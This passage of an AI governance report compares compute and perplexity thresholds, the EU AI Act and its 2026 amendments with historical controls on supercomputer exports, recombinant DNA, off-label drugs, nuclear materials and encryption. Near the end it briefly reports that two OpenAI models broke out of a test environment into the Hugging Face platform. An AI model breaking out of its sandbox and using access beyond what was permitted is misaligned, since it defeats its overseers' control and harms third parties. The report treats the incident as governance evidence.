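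The last increase in the limit came too early. The White House told Congress that 32-processor Itanium servers would be widely available in early 2002. GAO auditors contacted the ten companies that the White House had listed as makers of these servers and found that only Unisys was producing them by May (*Export Controls*, 2002). The forecast had come from the industry, which had asked for a higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not checked it independently.

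Defence officials told the auditors that the market had driven the choice of 190,000 MTOPS, not the military uses of computers at that speed. A year earlier, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers, and the new limit was 19 times that speed. The Commerce Department could reasonably reply that licensing a machine buyers can get elsewhere hurts exporters and protects nobody. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit. But a limit based on the market reflects which computers a government can still withhold, and the danger may begin at much lower speeds.

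Buyers could also combine machines that were each below the limit. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), people had linked ordinary computers into clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. But experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory said clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a purpose-built supercomputer. Still, controls on single machines could not keep that much computing power from a determined buyer.

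The MTOPS formula was becoming inaccurate too. It depended heavily on the clock speed of the processor and ignored, for example, how quickly memory could supply data. In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula overrated systems made from ordinary processors relative to specialised supercomputers. It had also become so hard to apply that experts could disagree about a machine's rating. The new formula is

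APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

where R is the peak rate at which each processor does high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for the vector processors used in specialised supercomputers and 0.3 for all others.

The new formula did not close the gap that clusters had opened. If standard network equipment connects the machines, an exporter counts only the fastest one. For example, 4,096 processors, each with a peak rate of 0.0052, score 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096, or about 6.4, in a Cray supercomputer with its own network. The same processors score 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4, or about 0.006, in a cluster of four-processor machines joined by ordinary Ethernet. Officials had in effect stopped trying to control ordinary clusters and kept the rule for equipment that few companies made.

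### Genetic engineering in America and Europe

American guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms, aged much better. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether the new bacteria they were making could cause disease. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that matched precautions to suspected danger. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and banned some experiments.

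The NIH designed the guidelines to be revised. Because they were a condition of NIH grants and not a statute, the agency's director could change them after public notice, with advice from a standing committee. Meanwhile, researchers testing the risks found that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. When they put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into it, the result was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed the rules substantially in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until most experiments needed only modest precautions.

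*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that governance like this might suit AI that is widely accessible but may pose great risks. But the NIH had two advantages that an AI regulator may lack. First, it funded much of the research, so it could enforce rules without a new law, whereas private companies fund most advanced AI. Second, reassuring evidence allowed the committee to loosen the rules, which scientists rarely oppose. The record does not show whether the committee could have tightened them against strong opposition.

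European lawmakers tied their rules on modified crops to how breeders make a plant. A 2001 directive, which replaced one from 1990, covers organisms whose genes people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally. It exempts mutagenesis, an old method in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants. After 2012, breeders increasingly turned to gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding any from another species. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover these newer methods. As a result, a plant with a single chosen change needed full approval, even though one with thousands of random changes from radiation did not.

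Negotiators from the European Parliament and the member states did not reach even a provisional deal on separate rules for gene-edited plants until December 2025. Canada had avoided much of this trouble by regulating plants based on whether they have a new trait, regardless of how the breeder produced them.

### Training compute as a threshold for AI

The EU's AI Act sorts many AI systems by their use, but for general-purpose models it uses a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but that September California adopted the same number in a law on the most advanced models.

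Compute appeals to lawmakers as a threshold. Developers can estimate it before training starts, auditors can check it against records of chip use, and the threshold exempts small companies because large training runs are expensive. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, accept that technical properties such as compute are easy to define and measure, but warn that they are often poor proxies for harm, which depends on how people use a model, and recommend using them sparingly.

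When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023, very few models exceeded it. The ChatGPT model that Russell described that year used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it. Epoch had also estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it takes only about a year and a half to cover the tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds, and today's leading models probably exceed both.

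If a threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models, rising budgets are a reason to raise it, as officials kept doing with computers. But better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that this compute had been halving about every eight months. At that rate it falls by a factor of about 23 in three years, so a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023 would now take about 4 × 10²³, not much more than the 2023 ChatGPT model did. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, but even 14 months gives a factor of about six. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, while missing new ones as capable as those it was meant to cover.

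These thresholds also miss the compute used to run a model, because they count only training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment. For a model with 175 billion parameters, a thousand attempts at a problem, each 10,000 fragments long, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU threshold. A user can get much better answers by using a thousand times as much compute on a problem, and still use a negligible amount compared with training. Export rules had a similar gap, because they applied to single machines and buyers could combine many into a cluster.

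### The proposal to pace AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a threshold that measures what training achieves instead of how much compute goes into it. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. To calculate it, a developer gives the model text it has never seen and notes the probability p that it assigned to each word fragment that actually came next. Over N fragments:

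loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private computer code. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when this loss, the same measure used in scaling laws, reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty) fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

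On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea that companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

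Perplexity solves one problem with compute. If a better method lets a company train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the compute figure drops but the perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit for three reasons. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward successful attempts at a task. Companies could easily game it. And a limit on loss would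 push them to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Good evidence supports the first objection. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* looks at models whose parameters anyone can download. It estimates that capability among those with equal perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A limit on perplexity might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov doubts that this carries over neatly to the leading companies' models, and a real limit would give companies a strong reason to put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

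Companies also measure loss on different text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, and Kaplan notes that this prevents anyone from comparing the two scales. A shared test would help, but a company could then make its model look worse than it is by keeping similar text out of the first stage of training and teaching the material later. Kaplan's post also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI's proposal does not include.

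### What makes a threshold last

A threshold stays useful as long as the danger at that level stays the same and regulators can still enforce it. Blood alcohol limits for drivers meet both conditions, because a given level impairs driving as much as it always did and police can still test for it. Thresholds for computers failed the second condition. A machine that could help a weapons designer in 1996 could still do so in 2002, but by then such machines were too common to control. Thresholds for training compute fail the first condition, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

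If a threshold has to change, it matters a lot who can change it and on what evidence. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. In California, a state department will recommend updates every year from 2027, but they will take effect only if legislators adopt them. The export record suggests that frequent revision is not enough if the regulated industry supplies the forecasts, whereas the NIH committee could rely on experiments. Efficiency gains may also require an AI regulator to lower its threshold, which would bring new companies under the rules. American officials never tried lowering the threshold for computers between 1992 and 2002.

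How precise a threshold must be depends on what crossing it triggers. If it triggers only a report or tests, a wrong number wastes some effort or misses some models, and officials can correct it the following year. Pre-market approval, which makes the developer wait for the regulator, can do without such a number. OpenAI's proposal would stop a company from building a more capable model until it had better safeguards, so small errors would matter much more. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by only 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the models that began to solve open mathematical problems, so a dispute over 0.02 would be about almost a tenth of that drop.

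## How drugs, reactors and computers escaped their intended uses

American officials limited the speed of exported computers because they had no reliable way to limit what buyers did with them. With other products, regulators have tried to control use by approving a product for one purpose and keeping it from others. The difficulty of doing this depends partly on how general the product is. Most drugs have a handful of plausible uses and nuclear technology has two main ones, power and weapons, while a computer can be used for anything people can write a program to do.

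### Drugs and their labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for particular uses. The label, which includes the prescribing information for doctors, names the disease, the kind of patient and the dose. But doctors may prescribe the drug for something else, which is called off-label use. They may also give a child a drug tested only in adults, or continue a treatment for years when it was tested for only eight weeks.

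Congress deliberately left doctors free to prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Schultz (1996), then the FDA's deputy commissioner for policy, told senators in *Testimony on Unapproved Uses of Prescription Drugs* that Congress had not intended the agency to interfere with the practice of medicine. Bodie (2021) explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* that the FDA regulates drugs and their manufacturers, while the states regulate doctors and pharmacies. This freedom benefits patients because companies often don't test their drugs on children or on people with rare diseases, so a doctor who kept to the label might have nothing to offer them. The FDA does restrict who may prescribe or dispense a few dangerous drugs, such as thalidomide.

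Manufacturers have much less freedom, because they may not promote a drug for uses the FDA has not approved. Congress wrote the 1962 effectiveness requirement to cover every later claim as well as the first. Some senators feared that a company would otherwise win quick approval for a narrow use and then advertise the drug for anything. Schultz gave the example of interferon alfa-2b, which the FDA first approved for hairy cell leukaemia, a cancer with 300 to 400 American cases a year, and later for chronic hepatitis B and C, with tens of thousands of cases. If the company could have advertised the drug for hepatitis from the start, it would have had little reason to pay for the hepatitis trials.

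Doctors often prescribe drugs for unapproved uses. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, compared the reasons American doctors prescribed 160 common drugs in 2001 with the approved uses, and found that 21% of prescriptions were off-label. They checked each off-label use in a standard reference work and found little or no good evidence for 73% of the off-label prescriptions. Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006) puts the number of these poorly supported prescriptions at 109 million out of 725 million, or about 15%.

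The off-label share was highest for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug, at 83%. Doctors commonly prescribed it for bipolar disorder and chronic pain without adequate evidence for either. Anson's *Over 15 Million Americans Prescribed Gabapentin Despite Warnings* reports that the number of Americans taking it rose from 5.8 million in 2010 to 15.5 million in 2024. Doctors still routinely prescribe it off-label.

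A newer estimate of off-label use varies with the definition. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, examined 1.6 million prescriptions that Americans reported in household surveys from 2016 to 2021. Their broad test counts a prescription as on-label if the patient has any condition for which the FDA has approved the drug, and by that test 25% were off-label. Their narrow test requires the approved condition to be the one the survey links to that prescription, which raises the off-label share to 44%. The broad test misses off-label use by people who have an approved condition but take the drug for something else. The narrow test probably counts some recording errors as off-label use. Pharmacy records cannot settle the question because, as Bodie points out, doctors don't have to write the reason on a prescription.

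Blankart and Lichtenberg also found that 54% of prescriptions went to people with a condition for which the label advises against the drug. That figure is doubtful, because they also cite British records in which such prescribing affected about 4 in 1,000 patients a year among those on several drugs. They used broad disease categories and counted any condition the patient had, which may explain much of the difference.

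Off-label use is often good medicine. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, relies on a reference guide that lists 451 accepted uses for 43 cancer drugs, and Bodie reports that 56% of those uses are off-label. But off-label use can also do serious harm. In the late 1980s doctors began giving encainide and flecainide, two drugs for dangerous heart rhythms, to heart attack patients who had extra heartbeats they could not feel. Patients with many extra beats die more often, so suppressing the beats seemed logical, and articles in reputable journals supported the practice. When the NIH tested it, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo, according to Schultz.

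A Canadian study that Bodie describes found that off-label prescriptions with strong evidence behind them had about as many adverse events as on-label ones. The extra risk was in off-label prescriptions without such evidence. This suggests that a regulator should worry less about whether a use is on the label than about whether anyone has tested it. But once doctors adopt a new use, the manufacturer gets the sales without a trial, so it rarely pays for one.

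Manufacturers have often broken the rule against promoting drugs for unapproved, or off-label, uses. Over three decades, nearly all the major ones paid penalties for doing so, totalling tens of billions of dollars, according to a 2018 article that Dermatology Times summarises. In 2012, a federal appeals court weakened the rule by overturning the conviction of a sales representative who had promoted off-label uses of Xyrem, a drug for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. According to Justia's *United States v. Caronia* (2012), the court found that the government had punished the defendant's speech, in violation of the First Amendment. It limited its ruling to approved drugs that doctors may lawfully use off-label. Because Congress left doctors free to prescribe drugs this way, the government has a harder time justifying a ban on salespeople promoting those uses.

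### Reactors and plutonium

Governments tried to confine nuclear technology by controlling its materials, but power stations and bombs need the same ones. Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. When uranium-238 nuclei absorb stray neutrons, they become uranium-239, most of which decays over several days into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Plutonium-239 fissions easily and can fuel either a reactor or a bomb. An ordinary uranium reactor therefore makes plutonium whether or not its owner wants it. A large power reactor produces roughly 250 kilograms a year, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. To extract the plutonium, a country has to dissolve the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium from the rest, a process called reprocessing.

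The other route to a bomb is enrichment, raising the share of uranium-235. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. If an ideal plant removed 844 of the other atoms, the remainder would be about 4.5% uranium-235, enough for most power reactors. Removing another 148 or so would bring it to about 90%, enough for a weapon. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has therefore already done most of the work of enriching it for a weapon.

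American officials recognised the problem early. In 1946 a board of consultants to the State Department, which included Robert Oppenheimer, studied how to control atomic energy internationally. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, concluded that peaceful and military development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". If nations merely promised not to build bombs, their neighbours would have to rely on that promise alone.

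The board unanimously rejected a ban that relied on inspectors alone. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* mentions an estimate that a single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments. The board also thought that good scientists would not want a job looking for other people's bad faith. Inspectors who did no research themselves could miss a new process because they would not know what to look for. The board proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities, such as uranium mining and enrichment, and leave the safer ones to nations. The United States took a revised version to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union opposed it, and the plan failed.

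Largely against the board's advice, governments then spread reactors around the world in exchange for promises of peaceful use, and added inspections gradually. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not provide for the inspections that later became standard. CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts of heat, and a reactor of this type makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. In 250 days at full power, it could make about 9 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb. India separated some of the reactor's plutonium and used it in a nuclear test on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and argued that it had kept its promise.

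The countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set common conditions for sales. One condition was safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 1978 the United States went further and refused nuclear exports to most countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

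Under safeguards of this kind, inspectors can account only for material they know about. Iraq had accepted these safeguards, but it acquired enrichment technology largely in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, writes that Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. In 1983 the CIA had mistakenly focused on reactors, judging that an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign supplier providing a large one fairly soon.

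After Iraq, the IAEA began to look for undeclared activities as well as checking declared ones. Under an additional agreement it introduced in 1997, countries report more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs, since a trace of enriched uranium on a wall can reveal what a plant has been making. Countries have to accept this agreement separately, and some have not.

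Scholars disagree about whether spreading peaceful nuclear technology has also spread nuclear weapons. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and Kroenig's own research concerns a narrower category, help with sensitive technology. Fuhrmann's correlation may partly run the other way, because a government already tempted by the bomb has more reason to seek civilian help.

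Miller makes the most direct case against the view that nuclear power leads to nuclear weapons. By 2009, 28 countries had built, inherited or started building power reactors without ever pursuing a weapon. Seventeen countries pursued one between 1954 and 2009. Only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier, but argues that they also make one politically harder. Foreign suppliers and inspectors get a close view of the country's nuclear industry, and sanctions can cut off its fuel. When Miller was writing, only 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

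Fuhrmann and Miller may both be largely right, because they measured different things. Miller counted power stations, while Fuhrmann also counted research reactors and training. India's test belongs in Fuhrmann's evidence, since CIRUS generated no electricity. Firm statistical conclusions are also hard to draw from 17 countries, so Miller's failure to find a significant effect does not rule out a moderate one. For a regulator, the most useful part of Miller's argument is that the restraints came from governments, which feared that power programmes would lead to bombs and set export conditions to prevent it.

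### Computers that run any program

The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, to calculate firing tables, which tell gunners how to aim for a given range and wind. ENIAC could work out a shell's path in about 30 seconds, which took a person with a desk calculator about 20 hours. But the war had ended by the time the machine was ready in late 1945, and its first major job, begun before its official opening, was a calculation for Los Alamos on whether a proposed hydrogen bomb would work. The results seemed encouraging, but further calculations in 1950, some of them on ENIAC, showed that the design would probably fail. That same year, meteorologists used ENIAC to make the first computerised weather forecasts.

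ENIAC could take on a new task without being rebuilt, but the change was slow at first. Operators had to set thousands of switches and plug in cables, which could take days. Stored-program computers, which followed within a few years, removed that obstacle by keeping their instructions in memory as numbers, like the data. The processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and goes on to the next one, unless the instruction makes it jump elsewhere, for instance if the last result was zero. Operators can give such a machine a new use just by loading different numbers.

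In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing described simple imaginary machines that could carry out any calculation for which someone can write down exact steps. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other if its input included a description of that machine. Real computers are close to this universal machine, except that their speed and memory are limited. A computer that can prepare a payroll can therefore also simulate a bomb, given enough memory and time.

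Turing's reasoning shows why a regulator could not perfectly check every program before it runs. Suppose a company sells a checker that can always tell correctly whether a program will ever calculate a bomb design. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then calculates the design if the verdict is "harmless" and stops if it is "harmful". The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist. An imperfect one may still be useful, as antivirus software is, but people who want to evade it can keep looking for its mistakes.

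The US government tried to limit exports of encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and found that programs are hard to confine. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. An intelligence agency could try all 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) such keys. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and two larger machines. Products sold in the US could use 128-bit keys, of which there are about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

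Strong encryption spread overseas despite US export limits. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and people soon copied it abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules treated books differently from software, and anyone abroad could scan the pages back into a computer. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, persuaded a federal court that source code is speech under the First Amendment, the same protection that later helped the Xyrem salesman. American companies also complained that foreign rivals were selling encryption products that US companies could not export. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits and let companies export ordinary encryption products with keys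 of any length after a one-time review.

### What stood between the product and its use

| Technology | What regulators controlled | Where control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | What manufacturers may claim, and who may prescribe | Doctors prescribed for untested uses; companies promoted them |
| Nuclear technology | Uranium, plutonium and the equipment to process them | India used a reactor without modern safeguards; Iraq enriched uranium in secret |
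| Computers | Exports of fast machines and strong encryption | Users could write any program and copy it at almost no cost |

Limits on use worked best when misuse required a scarce physical material or a licensed person's consent. A bomb requires kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal. Someone who wants a prescription drug for an unusual purpose needs a doctor, who is trained and could lose their licence. Encryption software had neither safeguard once a copy was on the internet. Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology, encryption, genetic engineering and the internet, treats the difference between physical and nonphysical assets as one of the main lessons for governance.

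An inspector, however, tries to keep nuclear material to its declared use, while a doctor decides whether to depart from a drug's label, and on Radley and colleagues' figures does so about one time in five. American law has failed badly at keeping drugs to their labels, if that was its aim. It has done better at keeping the decision with someone who is accountable for it, though the heart-drug deaths show that a whole profession can make the same mistake in good faith. A country can tolerate millions of off-label prescriptions a year because most of them do limited harm, but no one would accept a nuclear safeguards system that missed a fifth of all diversions.

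Besides physical inputs, Vermeer stresses consensus on norms, which also differed between the nuclear and encryption cases. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, while banks and software companies wanted strong encryption to spread. Officials might have resisted the copying of encryption software for longer if fewer people had wanted it.

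An input can also stop being scarce, as fast computers did during the 1990s. Uranium enrichment has become easier too. Miller cites Scott Kemp's finding that a country with fairly modest technical skills could build gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. A small centrifuge plant needs no reactor and gives off almost nothing that outsiders can detect. It still needs uranium and centrifuge parts, so inspectors now have more reason to watch mines and parts makers. They can less safely assume that a country seeking nuclear weapons will start by ordering a reactor.

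## Regulating an AI model that has no single use

Economists call an invention that spreads through a whole economy a general purpose technology. In *General purpose technologies* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave three criteria: people use the technology in many industries, it keeps improving for a long time, and it leads to further inventions that depend on it. Electricity meets all three. Factories, railways and homes adopted it, generators and motors improved for decades, and engineers went on to invent the refrigerator and the radio.

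AI is probably a general-purpose technology, as steam engines and computers were, but that alone would not make it hard to regulate. People use electricity through appliances that each have a specific function. A committee writing a safety standard for toasters can limit how hot the outside may get, because everyone knows what a toaster is for. A general-purpose AI model is a single product with many functions, so the same model, unchanged, can draft a contract for one customer and check a spreadsheet for the next.

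### How many jobs one model touches

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this in *GPTs are GPTs*, where the second "GPTs" stands for "general purpose technologies". Human raters and an AI model judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of about 19,000 work tasks, drawn from a US government database of occupations, without lowering quality. About 15% of tasks passed with the model alone, and roughly half passed when the raters assumed that other companies would build software around it. Under that second assumption, about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks pass.

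Those were judgements about what might happen, whereas Anthropic's Economic Index sorts real conversations with its Claude models by the work task they resemble. In January 2026 it found people using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% a year earlier. The later figure pools several samples, so part of the rise may come from having more data. A task counts even if few of the people who do it use Claude, so the 49% figure is consistent with AI assisting in only about 6% of work tasks at the end of 2025. A regulator who wanted to list one model's uses would still have to go through about half the occupations in the country.

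### A law sorted by purpose

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act started from a list of uses. It proposed banning a few, such as some forms of social scoring, and classed others as high-risk, including hiring, exam grading and credit scoring. High-risk systems would need documentation, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. The rules for a system depended on its "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider described in the instructions and sales material, much as a drug label states what the drug is for. This left a gap for products whose providers name no particular purpose.

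The EU member states' first solution shows how hard the gap was to close. In December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, their ministers agreed to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that someone might use for a high-risk purpose. But a provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all such uses in its instructions, unless it had good reason to expect misuse. Almost anyone could expect misuse of a chatbot, so the exemption would rarely have applied, or lawyers would have argued for years about when it did.

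The final Act, published in July 2024, dealt with general-purpose models in a separate chapter. Every developer of such a model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models have further duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Both parts apply when a company puts a general model to a listed use. For example, an employer that has a general chatbot rank job applicants can take on the legal duties of a provider. This resembles off-label prescribing, where the doctor is responsible for the decision, except that the employer has no training comparable to a doctor's and depends heavily on the developer's documentation.

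In 2026 the EU postponed much of the older, use-based part. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026), is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with two new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
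| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The new bans cover AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, so a high-risk rule is much harder to apply without one. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. According to the Parliament's briefing, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. National governments were slow too. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*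 (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The deadline had been August 2025.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only bought itself time, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". The delay is weak evidence about how generality affects regulation, because many high-risk systems do one job, such as scoring loan applications, and the standards for them were late anyway.

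The chapter on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, is now the one the EU is enforcing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and says the office now expects the paperwork to be ready. As of October 2026 there were no official standards for these models. The Commission had not asked for any and was pointing developers to a voluntary code of practice.

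### Regulate the use or the developer?

Wang and colleagues think regulators should mostly regulate uses and their effects. AI systems that screen tenants, job applicants and borrowers raise similar worries about discrimination and unexplained decisions, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, legal documents and software, where the worries are unsuitable content, invented citations and security holes. Wang and colleagues call rules for the model as a whole "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because such rules have to leave out those details and rely on what all the uses share, mainly technical properties such as size.

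They make a similar point about testing. Someone who tests a loan-scoring system knows the right answers and the kind of inputs it will receive, and another tester can repeat the test. A general-purpose model was not built for any one task, so testers have to choose which tasks to test. The results may then be of little use in judging a product in which another company has retrained the model or given it new instructions.

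Responsibility is also harder to assign. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for harm it could not foresee, and nobody blames a telephone maker for crimes people plan by phone. Under American law, suppliers of parts are generally liable only if the part itself was defective or they took a substantial role in fitting it into the product. That rule assumes a court can tell the part from the product. When a company adapts a model by further training, it changes the part, and the court has to work out which changes caused the harm.

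These are good reasons to regulate a bank's use of AI as banking and a hospital's as medicine. They are weaker when the user is a criminal, who won't register as a deployer or read the instructions. A model may also cause harm before anyone has put it to use. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. A rule about hiring or lending would not have applied, because the models were still being tested. A member of the European Parliament who had led work on the AI Act complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

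The telephone comparison also understates AI developers' responsibility for how their models are used. A model can supply expertise itself, whereas a telephone only carries a conversation between people who already know what they want to do. A developer that runs its model on its own servers handles every request and can refuse any of them.

Wang and colleagues do not want to excuse developers, who are few, have great market power, and can change the systems they release. They would accept rules about the technology itself if rules about its use are impractical, the harm is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the benefits exceed the costs. Help with biological weapons is one of their candidates for such rules. Even there, they recommend looking at every step an attacker must take, since a person with a dangerous idea still needs materials and a laboratory. Screening orders for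 biological materials works whichever AI model the customer consulted, and is more like controlling plutonium than controlling software.

On this reading, the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Regulators can set separate rules for each use that has an identifiable, accountable user, while the developer has to deal with the misuse that nobody else can stop. The EU's law now roughly follows this division, though Wang and colleagues would object to how much it relies on compute as a criterion.

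### One model released under two names

Developers have tried to stop people using their models for certain purposes. For example, Anthropic's products Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

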